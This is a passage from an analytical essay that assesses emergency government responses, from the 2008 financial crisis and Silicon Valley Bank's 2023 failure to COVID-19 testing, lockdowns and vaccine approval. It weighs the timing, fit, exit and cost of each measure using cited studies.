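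- Prices gained nothing that the researchers could attribute to the ban. Banned shares did jump when the SEC announced it, but news of the government's bank rescue arrived at the same time. The stocks that the exchanges added in later days give a cleaner test, and they did worse than their partners throughout.

The effects of short-selling bans are easier to isolate in other countries, which had no bank rescue at the same time. *Short-Selling Bans around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2011) uses daily data on 16,491 stocks in 30 countries, where regulators imposed and lifted bans on different dates. In the 12 countries that banned short selling only for financial stocks, bid-ask spreads were 0.46 percentage points wider under a full ban, after adjusting for daily changes in the whole market. Banned stocks did no better in price than other stocks except in the United States, where the bank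 rescue may explain the difference. Bad news also took longer to show up in the prices of banned stocks.

Beber and Pagano found that small companies' shares suffered most, while Boehmer and colleagues found no effect on the smallest companies. The results probably differ because Japan and South Korea, which restricted short sales of every stock for more than seven months, account for 62 per cent of the ban days in the international data, while the United States accounts for 1 per cent.

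Neither study measured whether a ban prevented a bank run. Regulators argued that bans would protect banks' funding by holding up share prices, but both studies found evidence that the bans didn't hold prices up. Beber and Pagano also found that requiring short sellers to disclose their positions was associated with narrower spreads, so regulators had a milder option that may even have helped.

The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, told Reuters on 31 December 2008 that "on balance the commission would not do it again". The ban was an overreaction in the sense that it did harm and no one has found a benefit, though it may have been what Maor calls a deliberate overreaction, meant to reassure. It did little lasting harm because Section 12(k)(2) limited it to ten business days, or at most thirty calendar days if extended, and the SEC tied the end of its extension to the passage of the bank rescue.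 Several European regulators banned short selling again in March 2020, although this evidence had been public for years.

### TARP: a law for one purpose, used for another

The Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP, allowed the Treasury to spend up to $700 billion on the rescue. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September, and share prices plunged. Both chambers had passed a revised version by 3 October.

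The Treasury had told Congress that it would buy mortgage bonds from banks, but within two weeks it was buying shares in the banks instead. The law's definition of a troubled asset allowed this. The definition, which the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2024) reproduces in its final report on the programme, covers mortgages and related securities. It also covers "any other financial instrument" whose purchase the Treasury secretary considers necessary for financial stability, after consulting the Fed's chairman and notifying Congress in writing.

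The change of plan made sense arithmetically. The invented bank has $40 of capital behind $1,000 of assets, or 4 per cent. If the Treasury buys $50 of its bonds at their market price, the bank swaps bonds for cash and its capital stays at 4 per cent. If the Treasury buys $50 of new shares, the bank has $90 of capital behind $1,050 of assets, or 8.6 per cent. Buying bonds would have strengthened banks only if the Treasury had overpaid, and it would first have had to price bonds that nobody was trading.

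The Treasury also pressed nine of the largest banks to accept capital together, so that taking the money would not identify the weak ones. Supervisors could have handled dividends the same way a year earlier.

Some legislators felt deceived, with some justification, because the Treasury had described a different programme when it asked for their votes. But if the law had allowed only the original plan, officials would have had to choose between a poor remedy and a third vote in the House. For an emergency law, a broad definition with a duty to notify was a reasonable compromise.

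According to *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2023), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), the programme paid out $443.5 billion and had a lifetime cost of $31.1 billion, excluding $2.1 billion of administrative expenses. The CBO's final estimate is also $31 billion. Its breakdown below is in billions of dollars and omits one very small programme.

| Use of the money | Paid out | Net result |
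|---|---|---|
| Capital for banks | 205 | Gain of 16 |
| Extra support for Citigroup and Bank of America | 40 | Gain of 8 |
| AIG | 68 | Cost of 15 |
| Car makers | 80 | Cost of 12 |
| Support for credit markets | 19 | Gain of 3 |
| Help for homeowners | 31 | Cost of 31 |

The money for homeowners was mostly grants that did not have to be repaid, and without it the programme roughly broke even. The AIG figure leaves out shares that the government received outside the programme and sold for $17.5 billion, as the GAO notes. With those proceeds included, the Treasury as a whole made money on AIG, and TARP's cost falls to about $14 billion.

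Concluding from these numbers that TARP was a safe bet would be hindsight bias. The CBO's estimate of the cost peaked at $356 billion in April 2009, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's Latest Estimate of TARP*. By November 2010 it was $25 billion, and the CBO acknowledged that nobody could have foreseen such a low cost when Congress created the programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TARP program to cost U.S. taxpayers $25 billion, CBO says* (2010). The accounts also leave out the support that the same firms received from other federal programmes and the Fed, to which CBO's *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2018) attributes part of the low cost.

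### The stress tests of 2009

By February 2009 the banks had new capital, but investors still doubted them. The Fed and the other supervisors then examined the 19 largest, which held about two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system. They estimated how much each bank would lose over two years if the recession was worse than forecasters expected, with unemployment at 10.3 per cent in 2010. On 7 May they published the results for each bank. The 19 would lose about $600 billion in that scenario, and ten of them needed a combined $75 billion of extra capital.

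The Treasury had promised to supply whatever capital private investors would not. That promise mattered because a supervisor with no money to offer has a strong motive to report that every bank is healthy. European supervisors ran a much gentler test in July 2010 without a common rescue fund behind it. They passed the two largest Irish banks, and Ireland needed an international bailout four months later.

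The evidence that the American tests restored confidence is good but not conclusive. Nine of the ten banks raised the capital without more public money, some within weeks, and the price of insuring against their default fell. The tests also gave investors information they lacked. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino, economists at the New York Fed, studied how share prices reacted. They found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much, and that they marked down the banks whose gaps were larger than expected.

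However, share prices had begun to recover in early March, two months before the results came out, and the Fed was by then buying bonds on a vast scale. The tests were one of several causes of the recovery. They were cheap and relied on powers supervisors already had, so supervisors could have run them in the spring of 2008. Without TARP, though, they would have had no money to offer a bank that failed the test.

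### Dodd-Frank and whether crisis laws should expire

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 created a procedure for winding down failing financial firms that were not banks, which officials said they had lacked for Lehman. It also restricted the Fed's emergency lending under section 13(3) to programmes open to many firms, so the Fed could no longer make a loan like the one to AIG.

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks laws made this way are usually bad. In the abstract of *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she argues that Congress passes major financial laws only in a crisis, when it knows little about what went wrong, so it reaches for ready-made proposals that fit the problem poorly. She adds that the laws are bound to have flaws because financial markets change unpredictably, and that American checks and balances make them very hard to repeal.

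Dodd-Frank is 848 pages long, while the acts that founded the Fed in 1913 and reformed banking in 1933 are 31 and 37 pages, according to Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2025). Romano (2024) also measured the text of federal financial regulations over some eighty years and found large increases connected with crises, with an especially sharp one after 2010. Romano concedes that counting text can miss a regulator who stops enforcing the rules. The proposed remedy is a sunset clause, under which a law lapses on a set date unless Congress renews it. This would let legislators reconsider the law once they know more, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013).

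John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, agrees that reform comes only after crises but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that in normal times the banks win because they have money and a strong interest in the details of the rules, while the public is scattered and inattentive. Only a disaster gives reformers enough support to overcome them. Once that support fades, lobbyists weaken the law through exemptions and poor enforcement. On this view, a sunset clause would schedule the renewal vote for when the banks were strongest again. Others reply that Dodd-Frank did address the actual problem. *Regulating in the Light* (2014), whose title answers Romano's, describes the largest banks as opaque even to their own executives and still exposed to runs on short-term funding, conditions the act set out to end.

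Later events fit Coffee's account better than Romano's. Romano expects crisis laws to last, but in 2018 Congress loosened Dodd-Frank for banks with less than $250 billion of assets, and in 2019 the Fed relaxed its own rules further. The economist Joshua Aizenman has also modelled this cycle, in which long calm leads regulators to relax. But Romano is right that legislators in 2010 were guessing about much of what they wrote.

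Expiry dates worked well for the 2008 short-selling ban and money fund guarantee, which dealt with a panic that was bound to pass. They seem less suited to rules against runs by short-term lenders, because that danger is permanent and a rule that lapsed after five quiet years would disappear when supervisors were least worried. A compulsory review, with the rule staying in force in the meantime, would meet most of Romano's objection at less risk.

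### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender with about $209 billion of assets, had nearly the same weakness as the invented bank. It had put customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost market value as interest rates rose. Deposit insurance covered $250,000 per customer, and 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, according to the Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). Most of these deposits belonged to technology companies with the same kind of investor.

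On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and tried to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion, for a total of about four-fifths of its deposits. Regulators closed it on 10 March.

On Sunday the Treasury, the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guaranteed every deposit at the bank and at Signature Bank in New York, which regulators had closed that day. The FDIC normally must handle a failed bank in the cheapest way, but the law allows an exception when the whole financial system is at risk. The Fed also offered all banks loans against their bonds at face value, under a programme that would stop making loans after a year.

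The guarantee was a proportionate response to the danger, since large depositors at other mid-sized banks had good reason to withdraw their money on Monday morning. But companies with millions in one account also learned that they didn't need to check whether their bank was safe. The guarantee also did not save First Republic, which failed in May.

Supervisors had been far slower. The Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review in April, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's managers first, then found that Fed supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough about the weaknesses they did identify. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The review also blamed weakened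 regulations, Rugaber and Sweet (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure*. The review covered events only up to 8 March, so it did not judge the rescue.

Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, ordered a second review from a consulting firm, Starling. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that Fed staff had done the first one quickly and with a limited scope. In its initial findings, published in September 2026, Starling reported that supervisors knew or should have known of the main weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the run. It attributed the delay to a culture in which staff feared acting unless they were certain they were right, and to confusion over who could decide. It did not blame the looser rules, and it found no evidence that social media had started or sped up the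 run.

The part that clears the looser rules calls for caution. Bowman had voted for them as a Fed governor, and senators wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, who designed them. Campbell (2026) also reports, in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, that the preliminary findings mostly assess three earlier government reviews. But both of the Fed's reviews found that its staff saw trouble and were slow to act, and a fear of acting without certainty is close to what held back FAA headquarters in March 2019. The Fed has since begun sending senior officials a monthly list of unresolved concerns.

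### The four questions

- Timing: supervisors were about a year late on bank capital in 2008 and about a year late on Silicon Valley Bank. Once each panic began they acted within days. Unlike the FAA after the Ethiopian crash, they did not wait for data, because a run would have finished before any arrived.
- Fit: the money fund guarantee, the bank capital and the stress tests all gave lenders a reason to stay, which is what stops a run. The short-selling ban was aimed at people who were mostly reporting the problem. Lehman's bankruptcy, with no protection for those who had lent to it, gave every other firm's lenders a reason to leave.
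- Exit: the measures with a legal time limit ended on schedule. TARP had no such date for its investments, and the last repayment came in September 2023, though the Treasury had paid out most of the money by early 2011.
- Cost: even at the CBO's most pessimistic estimate, $356 billion, TARP would have been worth its price if it saved about 2.5 per cent of one year's American output. The recession was severe even with the rescue, so officials could reasonably believe in 2008 that it would. Silicon Valley Bank shows the price of delay more directly. The FDIC first put the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at the two banks at about $16 billion, which it charged to other banks. Making Silicon Valley Bank raise capital or sell bonds in early 2022 would have cost its shareholders a fraction of that.

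## COVID-19 in early 2020: tests and lockdowns

In February 2020, many American hospital laboratories could build a test for the new coronavirus, but an emergency rule kept them from using it on patients. For most of that month, the country depended on a single test kit, which was faulty.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed and made the test kit, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided which tests laboratories could use. Both are agencies of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose inspector general later examined them.

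### How declaring an emergency slowed testing

The FDA normally approves a test only if its maker provides reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. In an emergency the agency can grant an emergency use authorization, or EUA, which is temporary permission to use an unapproved medical product. The maker then has to show only that the product "may be effective" and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. There must also be no adequate approved alternative. An EUA ends when the emergency declaration behind it ends, or earlier if the FDA revokes it.

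This route was easier for manufacturers but created a new obstacle for hospital and university laboratories, which routinely design tests for their own patients. The FDA had long claimed authority over such tests but had rarely enforced it. After the health secretary's declaration on 4 February 2020 allowed the FDA to issue EUAs for coronavirus tests, the agency expected every laboratory to obtain one before using its own test.

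Emergency use authorization for a COVID-19 test was difficult to obtain. A laboratory had to validate its test on samples of the virus, which few laboratories could get before mid-March. Of 226 developers who tried to get validation material, 173 found it at least somewhat challenging, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022). The FDA also required paper applications until sometime in February, and many laboratories did not know they could apply.

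### February 2020, day by day

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 February | The FDA authorises the CDC's kit, one day after receiving the complete application |
| 10 February | The CDC tells the FDA that 10 public health laboratories have trouble with one component, N3 |
| 12 February | The number of laboratories with the N3 fault reaches 26 |
| 15 February | The CDC reports a fault in a second component, N1, and starts to consider how laboratories could use the kits they have |
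| 21 February | The FDA learns that only seven public health laboratories are using the kit, and sends an official to inspect the CDC's laboratories |
| 24 February | The Association of Public Health Laboratories asks the FDA to let some members use their own tests |
| 26 February | The FDA lets laboratories leave out N3 |
| 28 February | Corrected kits have reached the CDC's network of laboratories |
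| 29 February | The FDA lets qualified laboratories use their own tests before it reviews them |

The kit tested for three stretches of the virus's genetic material, called N1, N2 and N3. The N3 test was a safeguard, designed to recognise related viruses in case the new one mutated. In many laboratories it gave a positive signal when no virus was present. Those laboratories could not test patients even if their N1 and N2 tests worked perfectly, because the authorisation covered only the complete kit. Letting them drop N3 required only data showing that the results would be as good, and no new materials. Permission came 16 days after the first report of the fault.

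The FDA was slow partly because it did not know how few laboratories were testing. It dealt with the makers of tests, and assumed that dozens of public health laboratories were running the CDC's test. Officials learned from the news media that they were not. When they asked the CDC on 21 February, it assured them that seven laboratories and its own facilities in Atlanta were enough. On 25 February, researchers running a flu study in Seattle began testing stored swabs for the coronavirus without permission, and found it in a local teenager who had not recently travelled.

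### Why the kit failed

The CDC had given the test-kit work to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and a budget of at most $300,000 a year. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) reports that the laboratory's lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. The laboratory had no written procedures for making test kits. Its staff worked with about four versions of the quality-control instructions and shipped kits before finishing the checks.

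The CDC also needed synthetic viral material to confirm that the kit could detect the virus. Careful laboratories make this material well away from the kit's ingredients, since a trace of it can cause a false positive. Outside manufacturers could not start for at least two weeks, so a CDC laboratory made the material and the ingredients at the same time, against its usual practice.

In *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, CDC scientists later traced the two faults to different causes. Synthetic material had contaminated N1 while the bulk ingredients were in a research laboratory for quality checks. N3 had a design flaw that let two of its ingredients bind to each other and produce a signal on their own. The FDA's inspector had concluded in February that the design was sound and contamination was to blame, which was right only for N1.

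BuzzFeed News, which obtained internal documents and interviewed health officials, blamed decades of neglect by Congress, presidents and the CDC's leaders more than it blamed the small laboratory. The auditors' staffing figures support that view. The faulty first batch need not have been a disaster, but it set the United States back most of a month because the FDA had authorised no other test and the government had no plan for the kit failing.

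### South Korea's different start

South Korea confirmed its first case on 20 January, the same day as the United States. A week later its health officials summoned representatives of more than 20 medical companies, asked them to develop tests and promised quick approval under an emergency power. The country had created that power after MERS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, killed 38 people there in 2015.

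South Korean officials approved the first company's kit on 4 February, the same day the FDA authorised the CDC's, and others soon followed. When the virus spread through a large church in the city of Daegu later that month, laboratories could test thousands of people a day. By 17 March South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people, while American laboratories had run about 60,000 tests, according to Reuters. That is about 5.6 tests per 1,000 people in South Korea and 0.2 in the United States.

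Both governments had lowered their standard of evidence. South Korea did it to bring in several manufacturers at once, so one bad batch could not have stopped testing. Testing only partly explains South Korea's success that spring, because health workers also traced contacts intensively and could get a membership list from the church at the centre of the outbreak.

### From too strict to too loose

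Under the policy of 29 February, a qualified laboratory could start testing once it had validated its own test and notified the FDA, and it then had 15 business days to submit a full application. The FDA also accepted validation on fewer patient samples and on artificial samples made by adding viral material to human specimens. Seven laboratories had notified the agency within a week, and 245 had by 11 May.

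The FDA's earlier caution had a basis. The agency found design or validation problems in 82 of the 125 applications it analysed for laboratory-developed tests, and some patients must have received wrong results. But the choice in February was between imperfect tests and almost none, and the FDA could have adopted the same policy on 10 February, when it first heard of the fault.

On 16 March the FDA relaxed its rules much further for antibody tests, which show whether someone has had the disease rather than whether they have it now. Developers could sell these tests without ever applying for an EUA, provided they validated them themselves, notified the agency and included certain information. The FDA wanted its overworked reviewers to concentrate on diagnostic tests, and it expected researchers to be the main users of antibody tests.

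By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market under this policy. Some makers falsely advertised theirs as FDA-approved or able to diagnose current infections. The agency had reviewed only 12 antibody tests by early May. People were also starting to use the results to make decisions about individuals, though even a fairly good test could not support such decisions.

Suppose 5 per cent of a population has had the virus. A test detects 90 per cent of past infections and is negative for 95 per cent of people who were never infected, the minimum accuracy that the FDA recommended in May. Among 1,000 people, 50 have been infected and 45 of them test positive. Of the 950 others, about 48 test positive by mistake. So more than half of those who test positive have never had the virus, and anyone who takes the result as proof of immunity is worse off than without a test.

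On 4 May the FDA required commercial makers of antibody tests to apply for emergency use authorization within 10 business days or stop distributing their tests. It had also begun checking the tests' performance with the National Cancer Institute, and by early 2021 two-thirds of the applications for tests checked there lacked adequate performance data. By November 2020 the FDA had removed 167 antibody tests from its list of tests allowed on the market. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, FDA officials have since called the March policy "flawed".

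The two relaxations differed mainly in what the FDA required after a test went on sale. Laboratories had a deadline for submitting evidence on their diagnostic tests, but makers of antibody tests had none until May, so the FDA had no routine way to find bad antibody tests.

### Hydroxychloroquine

The FDA made a similar mistake with hydroxychloroquine, which doctors had used for decades against malaria and lupus, an immune disease. Laboratory experiments suggested that it might block the coronavirus, and President Trump praised it on 19 March. The evidence in patients came mainly from small studies, including a non-randomized French study of 36 people.

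On 28 March the FDA issued an EUA that let doctors give hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine from the national stockpile to hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. Rick Bright, who ran the federal agency that develops medical countermeasures, later said he had pressed for this limit because senior officials wanted to make the drugs available much more widely. Demand rose anyway, and within days the FDA reported a shortage that affected people with lupus. On 24 April it warned that the drugs could cause dangerous heart rhythms.

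Meanwhile, British researchers were running RECOVERY, a trial that randomly assigned treatments to hospital patients. Within 28 days, 27 per cent of the 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine had died, against 25 per cent of the 3,155 on usual care. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out any large benefit. The researchers announced the outcome on 5 June, and the FDA revoked the drug's emergency use authorisation on 15 June, leaving the government with more than 60 million unused doses. The next day, the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

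The American authorisation lasted 11 weeks and produced almost no evidence of whether the drug worked. The British trial gave patients the same drug over much the same period and settled the question. The FDA could have limited the stockpiled drug to patients in randomised trials, which would have given some of them early access and shown whether it worked.

### Britain's lockdown a week late

Poor testing also makes it harder to choose restrictions, because officials cannot tell where the virus is. In Britain few people could get a test in early 2020. By 13 March officials had realised that there were several times more cases than they had thought. On 16 March the government asked people to avoid social contact and to stay at home if anyone in their household was ill. On 23 March it ordered a lockdown.

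The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published findings on these decisions in November 2025. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* calls the response of the UK's four governments "too little, too late". In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month" and concluded that by 23 March ministers had no choice but to lock down, because of their own earlier failures. She said that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July by 48 per cent, or about 23,000.

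The figure comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They built a model of the virus spreading through homes, hospitals and care homes in England, fitted it to records of deaths, tests and hospital admissions, and reran it with different lockdown dates.

| Change to the first lockdown | Estimated effect on deaths in England |
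|---|---|
| Start one week earlier | 25,600 deaths by 1 July instead of 48,600 (range 15,900 to 38,400) |
| Start one week later | 132,800 deaths by 1 July (range 91,900 to 180,700) |
| End two weeks earlier | 9,400 more deaths by 2 December (range 6,300 fewer to 26,800 more) |
| End two weeks later | 8,300 fewer deaths by 2 December (range 1,100 to 14,100 fewer) |

A simpler method gives an even larger effect. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found that confirmed cases rose by about 21 per cent a day before any restrictions and by about 6 per cent a day after the voluntary measures, then fell by about 4 per cent a day under lockdown. At 21 per cent a day, cases multiply by 3.8 in a week, so acting a week earlier would have prevented about three-quarters of them. Arnold and colleagues estimate that it would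 have saved 34,000 lives. When cases fall by 4 per cent a day, reversing that week of growth takes about 33 days, which is why they also estimate that the lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69.

### Disputes over the estimate

In a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, criticised how the inquiry had presented the 23,000 deaths. He objected that its executive summary treated a model's estimate as "established" and mentioned only the lockdown, although the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures a week earlier. Connah, the inquiry's secretary, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, but stood by the finding that the lockdown came a week late.

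By a rough calculation from the growth rates that Arnold and colleagues estimated, moving only the lockdown earlier would have prevented between a third and two-fifths of cases, about half the effect of moving the milder measures earlier as well. Much of the benefit of acting sooner would therefore have come from the milder measures.

Some statisticians doubt that a compulsory lockdown was necessary. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, worked backwards from daily deaths, using the known spread of times between infection and death, to estimate how many people caught the virus each day. By their estimate, infections in England peaked before each lockdown began. Two random-sample surveys of the population suggested that the peaks came slightly earlier still. They add that governments impose lockdowns only while cases are rising, and every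 wave eventually falls, so a fall after a lockdown is weak evidence that the lockdown caused it.

This seriously challenges the model behind the inquiry's figure. Knock and colleagues let the trend in transmission change only on dates when policy changed, so their estimates of a policy's effect could easily include changes that people had made on their own. However, Arnold and colleagues found that confirmed cases were still growing under the voluntary measures. The case counts and the death records therefore support different conclusions about whether those measures were enough.

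Other critics reject the estimate outright. A writer in UnHerd (2025) called it "simply not credible", citing an analysis in which the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke combined many earlier studies and found that lockdowns cut Covid deaths by just over 3 per cent on average. They compared compulsory lockdowns with recommendations alone, so their result suggests that compulsion added little, but not that the date of the first restrictions made no difference.

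If Wood and colleagues are right, the government could have relied on its voluntary measures, and introducing them sooner would still have saved lives. Hallett also thinks earlier voluntary measures might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. The two sides disagree about what the government should have done on 23 March but have similar views of the weeks before.

On 23 March, ministers could not have known whether infections were falling. Half of those who died did so more than about 23 days after infection, so that week's death counts mostly reflected infections from before any restrictions. Their advisers warned of an unacceptable loss of life. Given that information, the lockdown was reasonable. If ministers had introduced the voluntary measures a week or two earlier, they would have had time to see whether those were enough.

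### Measures that lasted too long

None of the four governments had a plan for ending the first lockdown when it began, and several acted late again in the autumn. Hallett found that a short lockdown in England in late September or early October could have shortened the lockdown that began on 5 November, and might have avoided it. In Scotland, quick local restrictions kept cases lower and avoided a national lockdown that autumn.

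Acting late and restricting too much were connected, because every week of delay at the start made the later restrictions longer. Knock and colleagues estimate that locking down one week earlier would have saved about 23,000 lives, while extending the lockdown by two weeks would have saved about 8,300.

Wood and colleagues argue that the whole package cost too much. They put the number of lives the British measures could have saved at 300,000 at most, with ten years of life gained for each, and the cost at £1 trillion in borrowing and lost output. That is about £330,000 for each year of life, more than ten times what the National Health Service normally pays for a new drug. But people would have stayed away from shops and offices during an uncontrolled epidemic anyway, so the policy caused only part of the £1 trillion cost. The comparison better supports the weaker claim that the costs deserved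 as much study as the benefits, and Hallett agrees that ministers did not examine the costs closely enough.

The best evidence that a measure went on too long comes from school closures. The sociologist Per Engzell and two colleagues compared Dutch pupils' test results before and after an eight-week closure in 2020. They found that pupils had lost about a fifth of a school year, as much as if they had learned nothing at home, even though the Netherlands had short closures and excellent internet access. In the United States, where some districts stayed closed far longer, Dan Goldhaber and colleagues found that pupils at schools in poor areas that taught remotely for most of 2020–21 lost about half a year of normal progress in maths.

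School closures reduced infections, though it is uncertain by how much. Sweden sent pupils over 16 home in March 2020 and kept younger ones in class, which let Jonas Vlachos and colleagues compare the two groups. Parents of pupils still in class were about 17 per cent more likely to test positive than parents of pupils at home, and teachers in classrooms were about twice as likely to test positive as those working remotely. A study in Japan compared towns that closed their schools in spring 2020 with similar towns that kept them open, and found no difference in the spread of the virus.

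Schools stayed open during England's second lockdown, and each infected person passed the virus to an estimated 0.88 others on average, so the epidemic shrank. But Knock and colleagues estimate that without the immunity people had gained in the spring, the figure would have been 1.05 and cases would have risen slightly.

Closing schools in March 2020 was a reasonable precaution, since nobody knew how much children spread the virus. Keeping them closed became harder to defend as evidence arrived. Denmark sent its youngest pupils back in April 2020. England let pubs reopen on 4 July, before most pupils had returned to class. Los Angeles kept its public schools closed to most pupils for 13 months, until April 2021, by which time its teachers could get vaccinated.

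### The four questions

On tests:

- Timing: the FDA took 19 days from the first report of the fault to let laboratories use their own tests, during the month when finding early cases mattered most. It tightened the antibody rule after seven weeks.
- Fit: in February the rule blocked experienced laboratories along with careless ones. In March the antibody policy let almost anyone in.
- Exit: the 29 February policy had a deadline for evidence, and the antibody policy had none until May.
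- Cost: nobody can count the infections that went unnoticed in February. The bad tests also did harm, but the FDA could find and remove them later.

On drugs:

- Timing: the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine quickly, and revoked it ten days after the British researchers announced their results.
- Fit: limiting the drug to hospital patients reduced the danger, but the evidence did not justify using it outside a trial.
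- Exit: the FDA could revoke the EUA at any time, but had set up no study to tell it when it should.
- Cost: lupus patients faced shortages, and hospitals treated people with a useless drug when they could have been testing it.

On lockdowns:

- Timing: British ministers were at least a week late in March 2020 and late again that autumn.
- Fit: a national lockdown was a crude measure that officials needed partly because they had too few tests to do anything narrower. Long school closures fitted worst, because children had little to fear from the virus and lost the most from the measure.
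- Exit: there was no plan in March 2020. Ministers ended the 2021 lockdown more carefully, by weighing infections against the protection from vaccines.
- Cost: earlier action would probably have saved both lives and weeks of lockdown, so the usual choice between health and the economy did not apply to the first decision. It did apply to the later one of how long to continue.

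## COVID-19 vaccines: fast approval and the safety pauses of 2021

The vaccines that let Britain leave its last lockdown reached the public within a year of the virus's discovery, while a new vaccine normally takes most of a decade. Regulators had to decide how much evidence to demand before millions of healthy people took them and, a few months later, how to respond when some of those people developed dangerous blood clots.

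### How developers saved years

Companies normally test a vaccine in three phases. In phase 1 they give it to a few dozen volunteers to look for obvious harm, and in phase 2 to a few hundred to choose the dose. In phase 3 they give tens of thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and compare how many in each group fall ill. Each phase costs far more than the one before, so companies usually wait for results before paying for the next.

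In 2020 vaccine developers overlapped the trial phases. Pfizer, an American company working with the German firm BioNTech, ran them as one continuous trial and began its large final stage on 27 July. Moderna, another American company, started its phase 3 trial the same day.

Governments took on much of the financial risk. Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, agreed in August 2020 to pay Moderna about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses while the trial was still recruiting. The government would have lost money if the vaccine had failed, but when it proved effective, factories were already making it. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief scientist, told NPR that the programme had done in six months what normally takes seven years (Michigan Public, 2021).

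Regulators also reviewed data as they came in, which left only the final trial results to review at the end. The British regulator authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020. The FDA followed on 11 December and authorised Moderna's on 18 December, both under the emergency route it had used for virus tests. For nine months, Americans relied on vaccines that had only this temporary status (Casciotti, 2022, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act's Emergency Use Authorization*).

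### The two-month rule

Overlapping the trial phases did not shorten the time needed to watch volunteers after their last dose. On 6 October 2020, the FDA published guidance requiring at least half the volunteers in a phase 3 trial to have two months of follow-up after completing their doses. Two days later, *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* (Mezher, 2020) described its publication as a surprise. Because the trials had begun in late July, the requirement made a vaccine unlikely before the presidential election on 3 November (Medical Xpress, 2020), although President Trump had repeatedly promised one by then.

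In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, Krause and Gruber (2020), two senior FDA vaccine officials, explained the reasoning behind two months of follow-up. Harmful reactions to vaccines generally begin within six weeks, so two months gives doctors time to notice and investigate them. It also gives some indication of whether protection fades quickly. The FDA normally wants at least six months of safety data, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of data on effectiveness. Krause and Gruber warned that less than two months could destroy the scientific credibility of a decision to authorize a vaccine.

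The economist Garett Jones, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many lives were lost because of the vaccines holdup?* (2022), argued that releasing vaccines a few weeks earlier would probably have prevented 100,000 or more American deaths. Pfizer had considered applying once 32 volunteers had caught COVID-19, but it waited for 94 cases, announced its results on 9 November, and spent another 11 days collecting the required safety data.

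Brendan Borrell, a journalist who wrote a book about the vaccine race, thinks Jones's figure is too high because it assumes a delay of six to eight weeks. In an article excerpted in Hot Air's *How many Americans died because the FDA delayed the COVID vaccines* (2022), he puts the delay at two to three weeks at most, because the FDA still had to review the data and Pfizer had few doses ready. Those doses would have gone mainly to nursing homes, where about 5,000 residents were dying each week in early December.

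Borrell's numbers imply that vaccinating nursing homes two or three weeks earlier would have saved, very roughly, at most 10,000 to 15,000 residents, assuming the entire decline in deaths would have come that much earlier. The actual number would have been somewhat lower because no vaccine protects everyone.

The blog Maximum Progress estimates that approval in mid-November would have saved 17,000 or 112,000 lives, depending on the method. The lower figure scales down recorded deaths according to how many more people would have been vaccinated. The higher one comes from a model that also counts the infections those people would not have passed on. Both assume that all doses would have arrived earlier. That is plausible for the first few million, which were waiting when the FDA gave permission, but much less so for the rest. The evidence therefore better supports a loss of perhaps ten or twenty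 thousand lives than one of a hundred thousand.

The rule may also have protected public trust, but that effect is harder to measure. In polls by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who would take a vaccine fell from 72 per cent in May 2020 to 51 per cent in September, then rose to 60 per cent in late November. The rise followed the rule, but it also followed trial results showing about 95 per cent protection. Borrell adds that supply took about four months to catch up with demand, so enough people would have wanted the first doses anyway.

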